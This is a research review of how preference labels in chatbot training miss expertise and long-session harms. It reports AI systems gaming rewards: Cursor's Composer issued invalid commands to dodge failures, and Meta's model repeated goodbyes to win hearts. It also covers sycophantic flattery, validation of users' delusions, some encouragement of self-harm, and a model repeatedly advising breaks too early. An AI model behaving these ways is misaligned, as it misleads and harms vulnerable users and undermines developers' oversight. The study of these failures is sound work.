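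Using LLM judges instead of people might make some of these habits worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), which chose the more flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Newer models may do better.

Even an expert can't always check an answer when labelling it. Advice about a marriage, for example, may seem wise today and turn out badly in a year. *RLHS* (2025) argues that people who judge answers before they know the consequences can reward inaccurate or deceptive ones. In its experiments, training worked better when the evaluator saw a simulated outcome before judging the answer.

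### Different tastes, one score

Even when neither side is wrong, as with the office manager who wants a curt email and the newcomer who wants a friendly one, the reward model has to score one email above the other or score both the same.

By the mixture formula, an even split among annotators should give a gap of zero, leaving the chat model free to write either kind of email. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that reward models didn't behave this way. They trained one on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several annotators scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The average gap between the reward model's scores for two answers was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called a tie. When annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, the gap was 1.34, closer to the figure for agreement than to the figure for a tie.

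Part of the reason may be that developers often combine the labels on each pair by majority vote before training. Suppose five annotators from the pool with 5% lawyers judge the two briefs. Each has a 58% chance of picking A, but the majority picks A about 65% of the time. Training on the majority's choices would nearly double the reward gap, from 0.32 to 0.61, and with λ = 0.1 the chat model would write A more than 400 times as often as B. Majority voting isn't the whole explanation, though, because Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on every annotator's label, and these still scored disputed pairs much like agreed ones.

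More varied annotators can make a single reward model worse. *PrefMoE* (2026) describes tests on simulated movement tasks in which the number of annotators rose from 10 to 100 while the number of labels stayed the same. Several methods that learn a single reward got worse as the annotators' judgements became more varied. Chat is very different from simulated movement, but the same could happen to a company that adds a few experts and power users to its pool and changes nothing else.

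A compromise between annotators also may not resemble any of their views. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score every possible answer to questions from American opinion surveys, then converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The closest match was with people from the American South with less formal education.

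If reward models simply copied annotators, who mostly had degrees in the published surveys, we would expect the opposite. But the result is shaky. The seven models' rankings of the groups were fairly similar overall (average correlation 0.67) but less so for education levels (0.42). The conversion to percentages could also mislead, because a reward model that gives every answer nearly the same score will appear closest to whichever group is most evenly divided, even if it has learned nothing about that group.

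The match depended more on the reward model than on the group. On questions from PRISM, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 for one model to 0.93 for another, where 1 is a perfect match. Elle also tried describing the target group in the prompt, which hardly changed the scores and often made the match worse. The tests date from 2024 and didn't include professions, but they give little reason to think a company could fix the problem by telling its reward model that the user is a surgeon.

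### When pooling does little harm

Averaging tastes doesn't always reduce users' satisfaction much. Gölz and colleagues measure the loss as "distortion", the highest average satisfaction any permitted model could give users divided by the average satisfaction the trained model gives them. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users get half the average satisfaction they could have had.

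Their result for reward-model training was bleak. In the worst case, distortion grows exponentially with β, a number that describes how reliably people choose the answer they prefer. (At β = 5, someone who finds A ideal and B worthless picks A 99% of the time.)

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) shows that this explosion comes from a mismatch between the answers that annotators compared and the answers that the starting model tends to write, so it isn't inevitable. In a representative case, leaving aside slower-growing factors, distortion is proportional to β × B, where B is a cap on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probabilities in the two sets. If no answer is more than 20 times as common in one set as in the other, B is about 3. If the two sets are identical, distortion is proportional to β alone, which is the best any method can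 guarantee, up to a constant factor. The analysis assumes that training limits extreme reward scores.

According to the paper's summary for general readers, reward-model training does not usually break down just because users differ, and the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This is more reassuring for companies that collect labels on their own model's answers than for those that reuse old labels on other models' answers.

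However, "moderate" is relative to a low standard. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person makes only one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)). At β = 5 that is about 2.5, so even the best method could leave users with only about 40% of the satisfaction possible. Real groups of users are probably much easier to please than the worst-case group.

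A bigger limitation for this question is that Gölz and colleagues treat the people who compare answers as a random sample of the people whose satisfaction counts. They also analyse one prompt at a time, as though every prompt had plenty of labels. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* uses the same measure of success, so its reassuring result applies to differences of taste among users who label for themselves, but not to a pool with too few lawyers, a prompt that nobody labelled or a fault that annotators can't see. Distortion also concerns the average user, so it can be low even when a small group of experts dislikes the answers it gets.

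### Changing only the annotators

The most direct way to measure the gap's effect would be to change only who labels the answers and compare the resulting models. A few experiments do part of this.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* changed what annotators believed about a self-driving car. Some participants first watched it obey the traffic laws, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and others saw no video. All then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove either faster or more cautiously. Those who had seen the crash preferred caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. When people from each of those two groups were paired and their average answers differed, the one who had seen the crash was more cautious about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The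 researchers used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

The same researchers then simulated how mistaken beliefs affect training. An agent learned to cross a grid with cliffs from computer-generated labels based on an assumed rate of random moves. An agent that never moved at random scored 7.92 when the assumed rate was correct, but only 3.47 when it was 50%. An agent that moved at random half the time scored −7.36 with the correct rate and −8.45 with an assumed rate of zero. But when 10% of the moves were random, an assumed rate of zero led to a better score (3.11) than the correct rate (1.47).

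Mistaken beliefs could do similar damage in chat. Annotators who think a model is bad at arithmetic might prefer an answer that declines to do a calculation. Training on their labels would then make the model less useful to daily users who know it calculates reliably.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, trained chat models on different groups' labels. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. They then trained separate copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. They used direct preference optimization, which adjusts the chat model from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers.

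The choice of labellers made a small but consistent difference. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the difference between White and Black participants' ratings was 0.046.

Conservative and Black participants rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. One possible reason is that lenient ratings reward less careful answers, and annotators who overlook errors could have the same effect. Alternatively, GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness may be closer to that of the liberal and White participants. Each person also rated only five of the 1,761 answers, so the groups' training data probably covered different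 answers.

The way Ali and colleagues combined the ratings mattered more than who gave them. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for a majority vote. The extra training examples that come from keeping every rating don't seem to explain the difference, because averaging the ratings for each answer worked almost as well (0.229). A company that spends heavily on recruiting experts and then takes a majority vote could lose much of the benefit.

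No published study appears to have varied only the share of experts or power users among annotators and then measured the effect on the model that users received. *ResponseRank* came close by training reward models on MultiPref, but it varied the information about how strong each preference was. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows in theory that even minimal information about differences between annotators can improve training, but it does not test which differences matter in practice.

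A first version of the missing experiment on experts would be cheap because the labels already exist. A researcher could train one reward model on MultiPref's expert labels and another on its crowdworker labels, use each to train a copy of the same chat model, and ask experts and laypeople which copy they prefer. An experiment on power users would need new data. PRISM included few daily users, and its participants rated answers to their own prompts, so their ratings can't show whether heavy and light users would choose differently between the same two answers.

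## What do very long sessions reveal that short labels miss?

A preference label covers one answer, but a person in a long session is affected by hundreds of answers together. Annotators could therefore miss a problem that builds up over a conversation, even if they shared every user's knowledge and tastes. One example is the conversation about the marriage, in which forty answers in a row blame the other spouse.

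### How sound labels can add up to a bad conversation

Suppose a user sends 40 messages complaining about their spouse, and the chat model can respond to each by taking the user's side or asking how the spouse might see things. Annotators who read only the latest message prefer taking the user's side 75% of the time (the figures are invented). Those labels are reasonable, since a good friend would also mostly sympathise and sometimes ask an awkward question. A model that matched those proportions would ask about the spouse in a quarter of its answers, and its chance of taking the user's side all 40 times would be 0.75^40, or about one in 100,000.

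Training can amplify the preference in the labels. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer answer A, which takes the user's side, to answer B. In the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a reward gap of ln 3, or 1.10. If the starting model writes A and B equally often and the KL penalty has weight λ = 0.1, the trained model would write A about 3^10 ≈ 59,000 times as often as B. Over forty answers, it would almost certainly take the user's side every time, and most annotators would have picked each of those answers.

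The calculation assumes that the score doesn't depend on earlier messages. A reward model can take a whole conversation as input and could learn to score the fortieth agreement lower, but only from labels by people who had seen the first 39. At 100 words a message, an annotator would need about 80 minutes to read a 200-message conversation before labeling it.

### Distortion in Claude conversations

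In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues used language models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for three kinds of distortion in the rest, from none to severe. It rated potential rather than actual distortion because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do.

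| Kind of distortion | What happens | Example of a severe case | Usual course of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The model could leave the user with false beliefs | It confirms a delusion about a government plot | Gets worse |
| Value judgement | The user lets the model decide what is right or wrong | The user trusts only the model's moral guidance | Stays much the same |
| Action | The user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values | The model makes many decisions across the user's life | Mostly stays the same, but often gets worse |

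Severe reality distortion was the most common of the three severe forms, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two each occurred in more than one in 10,000. Including moderate cases, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. A company that picked prompts at random for labelling would therefore get a lot of code and few of these conversations.

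Some users showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations they had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These figures exclude regret that people never mentioned to Claude.

Many of the worst patterns ran over dozens or hundreds of exchanges. In one group of conversations, Claude spent 30 to 50 or more exchanges confirming that everyday events were evidence of a conspiracy against the user. In another, it morally judged users' partners over 15 to 200 or more exchanges. Some people asked for guidance before almost everything they did, over 40 to 300 or more exchanges. One question was whether to shower or eat first, and an annotator who saw only that question would have no reason to object to a clear answer.

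This last pattern is particularly hard to catch because the answers don't have to get worse as the session goes on. A company could look for escalation by comparing early answers with late ones, but that comparison may not reveal this pattern, since the three-hundredth answer may be as harmless as the first.

The study mainly compares conversations by subject rather than length, so it doesn't show that longer ones are more dangerous. It also treats each transcript separately, so someone who starts a new conversation every morning looks like many different people. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that test is lenient on a four-level scale, since a "severe" rating passes when the human chose "moderate". The classifier also made some odd mistakes, such as flagging users who told Claude to call them "Master" as having submitted to Claude.

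### Thumbs-up and the preference model

Users don't seem to dislike these conversations. The above-average share of thumbs-up mentioned earlier held for all three kinds of distortion in a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations. The share was also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted, or judged something, against their own values. The method partly explains this contrast, because Sharma and colleagues often identified those cases by the user's expressions of regret. But it makes sense that people would give lower ratings only for harms they had noticed.

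The ratings can't show whether the same users would have preferred a less agreeable answer, because the users never saw one. The ratings are still a warning for any company that trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (another name for a reward model). Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations, each ending in a message that invited a distorting answer, for example by presenting a claim to confirm. The researchers kept the 360 that most reliably drew such answers from a smaller model instructed to give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers picked the best from sets of up to 32. The rate of distorting answers changed little when the preference model picked from larger sets.

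A preference model that penalized distortion should have lowered the rate sharply, because even if only one answer in ten were free of distortion, a set of 32 independent answers would include at least one such answer 97% of the time. On average, then, the preference model seems to neither reward nor penalize distortion much.

A flat average could still hide opposite effects on different prompts, as in the sycophancy experiment by Shapira and colleagues. The grader, again Claude Opus 4.5, also sometimes classified apparently equivalent answers differently, and random errors of that kind would make a real preference look smaller. And since the test scored only one answer to each conversation, it couldn't show whether the preference model would give a lower score to the hundredth ready-made message in a row.

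### Heavy emotional use of ChatGPT

Anthropic's study looked at conversations, whereas researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) defined a power user as anyone who, on any single day, was among the 1,000 people sending the most messages in Advanced Voice Mode, a spoken version of ChatGPT. Anyone who qualified on one day stayed in the group afterward.

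The researchers followed about 6,000 heavy users for three months and compared them with randomly chosen users of the same voice mode. Automated classifiers searched more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as signs of loneliness or affectionate language. Most people's conversations were neutral or about tasks, and a small group produced a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. In a voluntary survey of 4,076 people, heavy users were only slightly more likely than the others to consider ChatGPT a friend. Heavy use alone is therefore a poor sign of emotional use.

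The same project included a 28-day randomised trial in which 981 participants had 31,857 conversations with ChatGPT, or a little more than one a day each. Those who used ChatGPT most reported more emotional dependence and less socialising, and longer use was associated with worse well-being. But the researchers randomly assigned only the version of ChatGPT and the instructions for using it, not the time people spent on it, so the trial can test the effects of voice and text but provides only observational evidence about length of use. People who were lonely at the start also ended up worse off, so loneliness may explain some of the heavy use.

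Classifiers are also more likely to flag long conversations by mistake. In the trial, one emotional message was enough to flag a whole conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will flag about 10% of ten-message conversations and 87% of 200-message ones, even if none of them contains anything emotional. Phang and colleagues adjust for this in an appendix, but other studies that count conversations with at least one bad moment have the same problem.

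### Chat logs from people who reported delusions

The most detailed records of long sessions come from people who say the sessions harmed them. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages from 19 users. They found participants through a public survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. The researchers left out logs with no evidence of delusions, so the sample can't show how common such cases are.

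A language model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed moderately well with those of human readers (κ = 0.57). It labelled more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic and 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking. The chatbots implied they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. The researchers checked by hand all 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed users to help in 56.4% of those cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%.

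Even here, the median conversation had only 14 messages, but the average works out to 82 because a few were very long. The shorter half can contain at most 9% of all the messages, so a study that sampled conversations at random would mostly miss the long ones where these people spent their time. Some short conversations were also connected. One user pasted the same text into each new conversation to carry over a chatbot's supposed personality.

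Moore and colleagues also report that conversations continued more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. The comparison adjusts for how far through the conversation each message came, and a message at the halfway point always has half the conversation left. The result therefore mostly means that romantic messages are more common in long conversations, and it can't show that they make people stay.

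*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used 19 users' logs from the same project to estimate how delusional messages from users and chatbots influenced later messages. Its statistical model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion, based on earlier messages whose influence fades over time. Users' delusional messages had a strong effect on the chatbot's replies, but that effect halved in less than half a turn. A chatbot's own delusional messages affected its later messages for much longer, with a half-life of about 2.5 turns.

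Influence that fades slowly can add up. If a fraction e^(−λ) of earlier influence remains after each new message, where λ is the rate of fading, an unbroken run of delusional messages builds up to 1 / (1 − e^(−λ)) times the influence of one. At the estimated rates, this is 1.3 times for the user's effect on the chatbot (λ = 1.51) and 4.2 times for the chatbot's effect on itself (λ = 0.27). A chatbot that had started to endorse a delusion therefore tended to continue, even without new prompting from the user.

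The chatbots' messages also helped to predict the users' later ones, which fits the idea that each reinforced the other. But this doesn't prove cause, because a bad night or a frightening news story could have affected both sides of the conversation without appearing in the logs.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger but shallower picture, based on 185 reports submitted to the Human Line Project's website. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the rest. Clinicians judged that 102 reports described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the beliefs in 50 of those 102. Among the 64 reports that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months. Only 42 reports mentioned intensive use, although the form may not have prompted people to describe it.

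These studies don't confirm each other as much as their number suggests, because all three drew on the same support group.

### The same message with more history

The best evidence about the effect of conversation length comes from an experiment that kept the user's messages the same. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users who had experienced delusions. At each point, the model saw the real conversation so far and wrote the next reply. The researchers then varied how much of the earlier conversation the model could see.

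When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the ordinary history of up to 20 messages, and 41.1% of the time when another 350 messages preceded that history. Each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and of romantic or friendly attachment by about 6, but had no clear effect on sycophancy.

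Only messages late in a long conversation have 350 earlier ones to add, so the two self-harm figures don't cover exactly the same cases, though an appendix repeats the main charts on a uniform sample. The extra history also came mostly from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and was full of bad replies for a newer model to imitate. Moore and colleagues tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of those replies statistically, and length still mattered. A stronger test would add 350 harmless messages instead.

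An annotator who saw only the last few messages would be judging the safer version of the model. The model behaves differently 350 messages into a session, and the labels don't measure that difference.

The replays also show why comparisons with the original logs can exaggerate how much new models have improved. GPT-5.4's replies were delusional 15.6% of the time, against 86.2% in the original conversations. But when the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, its rate was only 50.3%. They had picked stretches where the original replies were bad, so a second attempt would usually look better. The fairer comparison, 15.6% against 50.3%, still shows a large improvement.

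Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional user who drifts from mild odd experiences into psychosis. Four models never recognised the problem. Two versions of GPT-5.1 eventually did, but never advised the user to take a break from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned a possible mental health problem on day 3 and advised a break on 28 of the 30 days, which the researchers consider premature.

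Caution can build up over a long session, just as agreement can. Advice to step away may be a good reply on any one day but useless by the twentieth repetition. But the study ran each model through the script only once, and the fictional user got steadily worse, so it can't separate the effect of session length from the effect of increasingly alarming messages.

### What OpenAI has said about its safeguards

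OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users were in distress. In a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. Only about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random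 sample of 50,000 messages for labelling would contain around five of them.

OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge more than 1,800 answers. They agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71–77% of the time. If they rated about half of the answers undesirable, chance would produce 50% agreement, and κ would be between 0.42 and 0.54. Even with better-qualified annotators, then, labels for these conversations would contain a good deal of noise.

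The company also estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentioned new tests that simulate extended conversations. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses to suicide and self-harm in long conversations had improved by 50%. A rate can only rise by half if it starts at 67% or lower, so the May test must have been harder than the one behind the 95% estimate, or different from it. Without the starting rates, neither announcement shows how often the safeguards still fail.

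The May update also introduced short notes that carry safety information from one conversation to the next. In tests spanning several conversations, the notes improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the notes. OpenAI reports this as good news because the notes didn't make ordinary answers worse, but it also means that the company would have had no reason to add them based on preference labels from ordinary chats.

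### Long working sessions

A coding agent that misreads a request at the start of a long session may write hundreds of sensible-looking changes on top of the mistake. OpenAI reports that an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests hadn't caught. The company paused access, built new tests from what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and restored access. The example doesn't involve preference labels, but it shows that tests made for shorter tasks can also miss problems in long sessions.

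There is less evidence on whether reward models can score very long sessions. *PRMB* (2026), which tests them on counselling that extends over several sessions, notes that existing tests mostly use short conversations. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that reward models do significantly worse on long answers, but a long answer differs from a long conversation because an annotator can at least see the whole answer.

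*LongRM* (2025) comes closer, with a test that includes up to 128,000 tokens of earlier material. That would be enough for only about half of the steps in *TraceLab*'s coding sessions. *LongRM* also identifies two reward models that are built on language models able to read long texts but were never trained to judge such texts. They would still score a late step in a coding session, based on what they learned from much shorter examples.

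### Does length cause the trouble?

Long sessions could harm people, or people already in trouble could talk for longer. Both are probably true to some extent, and the evidence about the model differs from the evidence about the user.

The replay experiment is fairly good evidence that a conversation's length affects the model's replies. The replies got worse on several measures even though the user's last message was the same, so the difference can't come from troubled people choosing to write more. But this evidence applies to conversations that had already gone wrong, and an ordinary 400-message chat about gardening may not have the same effect.

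*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) states that a causal link between chatbots and psychosis has yet to be established. More than half of the people who reported their own experiences to Morrin and colleagues had a previous psychiatric diagnosis, which suggests that many were already vulnerable. However, *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that delusion-related language grew much less when the AI adapted its replies to the user's current level of it. This suggests that the replies affect the growth of such language, whether the user or the AI started it.

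Drawing people into delusions to settle the question would be unethical, but OpenAI could learn something from the reminders it already shows during long sessions. It could randomly vary when people first see one, then check whether those who stopped earlier were doing better a month later.

This question matters less for preference labels than for public health. Even if vulnerable people simply talk for longer, they still receive many of the late answers that annotators rarely judge. To find out what its labels miss, a company could take pairs of answers from late in real conversations, with the users' permission, and show them to two groups of annotators, one that sees only the latest message and one that reads the whole history. If both groups chose the same answers, the company would not need to pay annotators for the extra reading.

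## What happens when users supply the labels themselves?

Someone 200 messages into a conversation has already read it, so a company could ask that person to rate the next answer instead of paying an annotator to catch up. Users could also help with the rest of the mismatch. A lawyer who asks for a brief can check it, and an office manager can choose which of two draft emails to send. Users also label for free, and their prompts are the ones the model receives in actual use.

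Users give feedback in several ways. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates only one answer, so it isn't a preference label. A side-by-side vote is a preference label, and ChatGPT occasionally collects one by showing a user two answers and asking which is better, much as Arena and Scale do. Other feedback takes no extra effort. Programmers judge a suggested line of code when they accept it, or when they edit or delete it a minute later. People also react to bad answers in their next message, by correcting the model or rephrasing the question, and a language model can search conversations for these reactions.

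### Sorting attentive voters from careless ones

Users aren't paid to vote carefully, and some will click on anything to dismiss the request for a vote. A company can test paid annotators with questions whose answers it knows, but it can't test users this way because they choose the questions. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li propose a way to identify careless voters without reading the answers.

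The company sends each prompt to two models of unequal strength. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while careless ones should choose each about half the time. For each user,

P(vote for the stronger model) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often attentive people prefer the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.74, as for one pair of models in the paper, a fully attentive user votes for the stronger model 74% of the time, and a user who clicks at random does so 50% of the time. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from their votes and a guess about the whole population, then uses those estimates to improve the guess. It repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. The company then trains only on votes from the users with the highest estimated attentiveness.

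After 50 votes, the attentive user will have chosen the stronger model about 37 times and the random clicker about 25 times. Chance typically moves each count by three or four, so the method can usually distinguish the two users. With fewer than 20 votes each, their likely counts overlap a lot, and people with so few votes supplied 95.3% of all votes in Scale's application.

Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 votes each. In their main experiments, training on all the votes produced a model that beat the original in 58–67% of comparisons. Dropping the least attentive fifth of users added 1 to 6 percentage points. When the two answering models were equally strong, filtering added nothing, because attentive and careless users then vote alike.

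The formula's weak point is its assumption that μ is the same for everyone. Suppose the stronger model writes fluent briefs but sometimes invents a precedent, and a lawyer who checks every citation prefers it only 55% of the time. The formula gives this lawyer an attentiveness of 0.05 / 0.24 ≈ 0.21, about the same as someone who clicks at random on four votes out of five. A lawyer who preferred the weaker model overall would score zero. The filter would then discard these lawyers' votes, which are the ones the company most needs.

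The experiment couldn't reveal this problem because one reward model made every careful judgement, so the attentive users never disagreed with each other. Cai and Li recognise that μ can vary, and suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompt into account. But legal professionals wrote only 3.73% of the legal prompts in Scale's logs, so laypeople would largely set the expected rate for a legal group as well. A company could instead check whether a user's disagreements cluster in one field, as an expert's should, or turn up everywhere, as a careless user's should.

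### Complaints in the next message

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search 148,715 multi-turn conversations from WildChat for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. An answer that drew a complaint was labelled the worse of a pair. To produce the better one, GPT-4 summarised what the user seemed to want and wrote a new answer to match. The user never saw the new answer, so the label only guesses that they would have preferred it.

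Training on these labels raised the score of a small model, Phi 3, on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 24.3% to 34.9%. But training on a similar number of labels that GPT-4 produced without user feedback raised it to 32.5%, so the users' complaints account for at most a few points of the gain. For another model, Qwen 2, the labels made without users did slightly better. The complaints helped more clearly on prompts similar to those that had led to complaints, where a Llama 3 model trained on the users' labels won 45.5% of comparisons with the version trained on GPT-4's labels and lost 38.8%.

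Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) also got mixed results from this kind of feedback in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. Using the content of users' follow-up messages helped on short test questions but not on longer and more complex ones, which are closer to what demanding users send.

Tests that rely on LLM judges may miss some of the improvements that come from user feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers, for example by changing a command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes every account. They asked models to improve the answers, with or without simulated user feedback. A large model fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it, while a small model fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it. But when the large model needed the feedback to fix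 the error, an LLM judge preferred the corrected answer only 54.6% of the time.

With real complaints from public chat logs, that figure fell to 34%. This result is less reliable, because the automatic check of whether an answer had dealt with the complaint agreed only weakly with a human's (κ = 0.24). The results on planted errors should still concern any company that uses an LLM judge to decide whether expert feedback is worth having. The large model's accuracy as a judge was 87.7% on errors it could fix without help but 72.2% on errors it couldn't, where a user's knowledge adds most.

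Many complaints don't apply to other users. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe may later add that it should be vegan, which doesn't make the first recipe a bad answer. A model classified only 47.9% of the complaints as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question.

### Code that developers keep

Programming tools get a verdict on almost everything they suggest. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its Tab model on whether developers accept the code it proposes as they type. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

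0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. Cursor gives users a new version, collects their responses and is ready for the next training step within about two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted a 28% higher share of them, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Developers benefited from having fewer bad suggestions to reject, but these figures don't show that the code got better.

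Acceptance rates can also be a misleading target because focusing heavily on them can favour many short, simple suggestions, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*. GitHub now also counts how many of the suggested characters stay in the code, and reports a 20% increase in that number for its newer model.

Cursor has since extended the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out larger programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report a live test in which edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the improvement in users' reactions.

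Training on live use also rewarded some unhelpful tricks. At first, Cursor discarded examples where Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

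Coding is close to the best case for user feedback, because developers usually find out quickly whether code works, and they judge it by keeping or deleting it, whether or not they like the model's manner. A chat company has no record of whether a surgeon acted on an answer about blood thinners or how the patient did.

### Hearts on Meta AI

Chat companies mostly have to rely on the feedback users choose to give. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users would attach a heart to an answer from Meta's chatbot. They combined it with two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both trained on annotators' preference labels. They gave users three versions of the chat model, which differed only in how much the predicted hearts counted in training.

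| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 answers | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 100 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

The smaller gain in hearts could be almost nothing, since its margin of error runs from about 1% to 19%. The larger gain of 28% is reliable, and it was greatest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

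"Bye" became more common in the model's answers because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. Answers containing the word were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The version of the model with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to a user who was typing gibberish.

Han and colleagues describe the models as maintaining helpfulness and safety, which understates a 16% drop in the helpfulness score. That score comes from a reward model that learned from annotators, so the drop shows that training for users' hearts moved the model away from what annotators had rewarded. It doesn't prove that users got less help. It could mean that the annotators had the wrong priorities or that hearts are a bad measure of help. The goodbyes and the heart model's poor ability to tell true answers from false ones make the second explanation hard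 to dismiss.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI added a similar signal to ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. An update to GPT-4o, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, included a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. The updated model flattered users, and OpenAI said it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

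OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller and more cautious account in May, OpenAI said it believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison with the thumbs signal removed. The explanation is plausible, especially given Meta's results, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from users' ratings.

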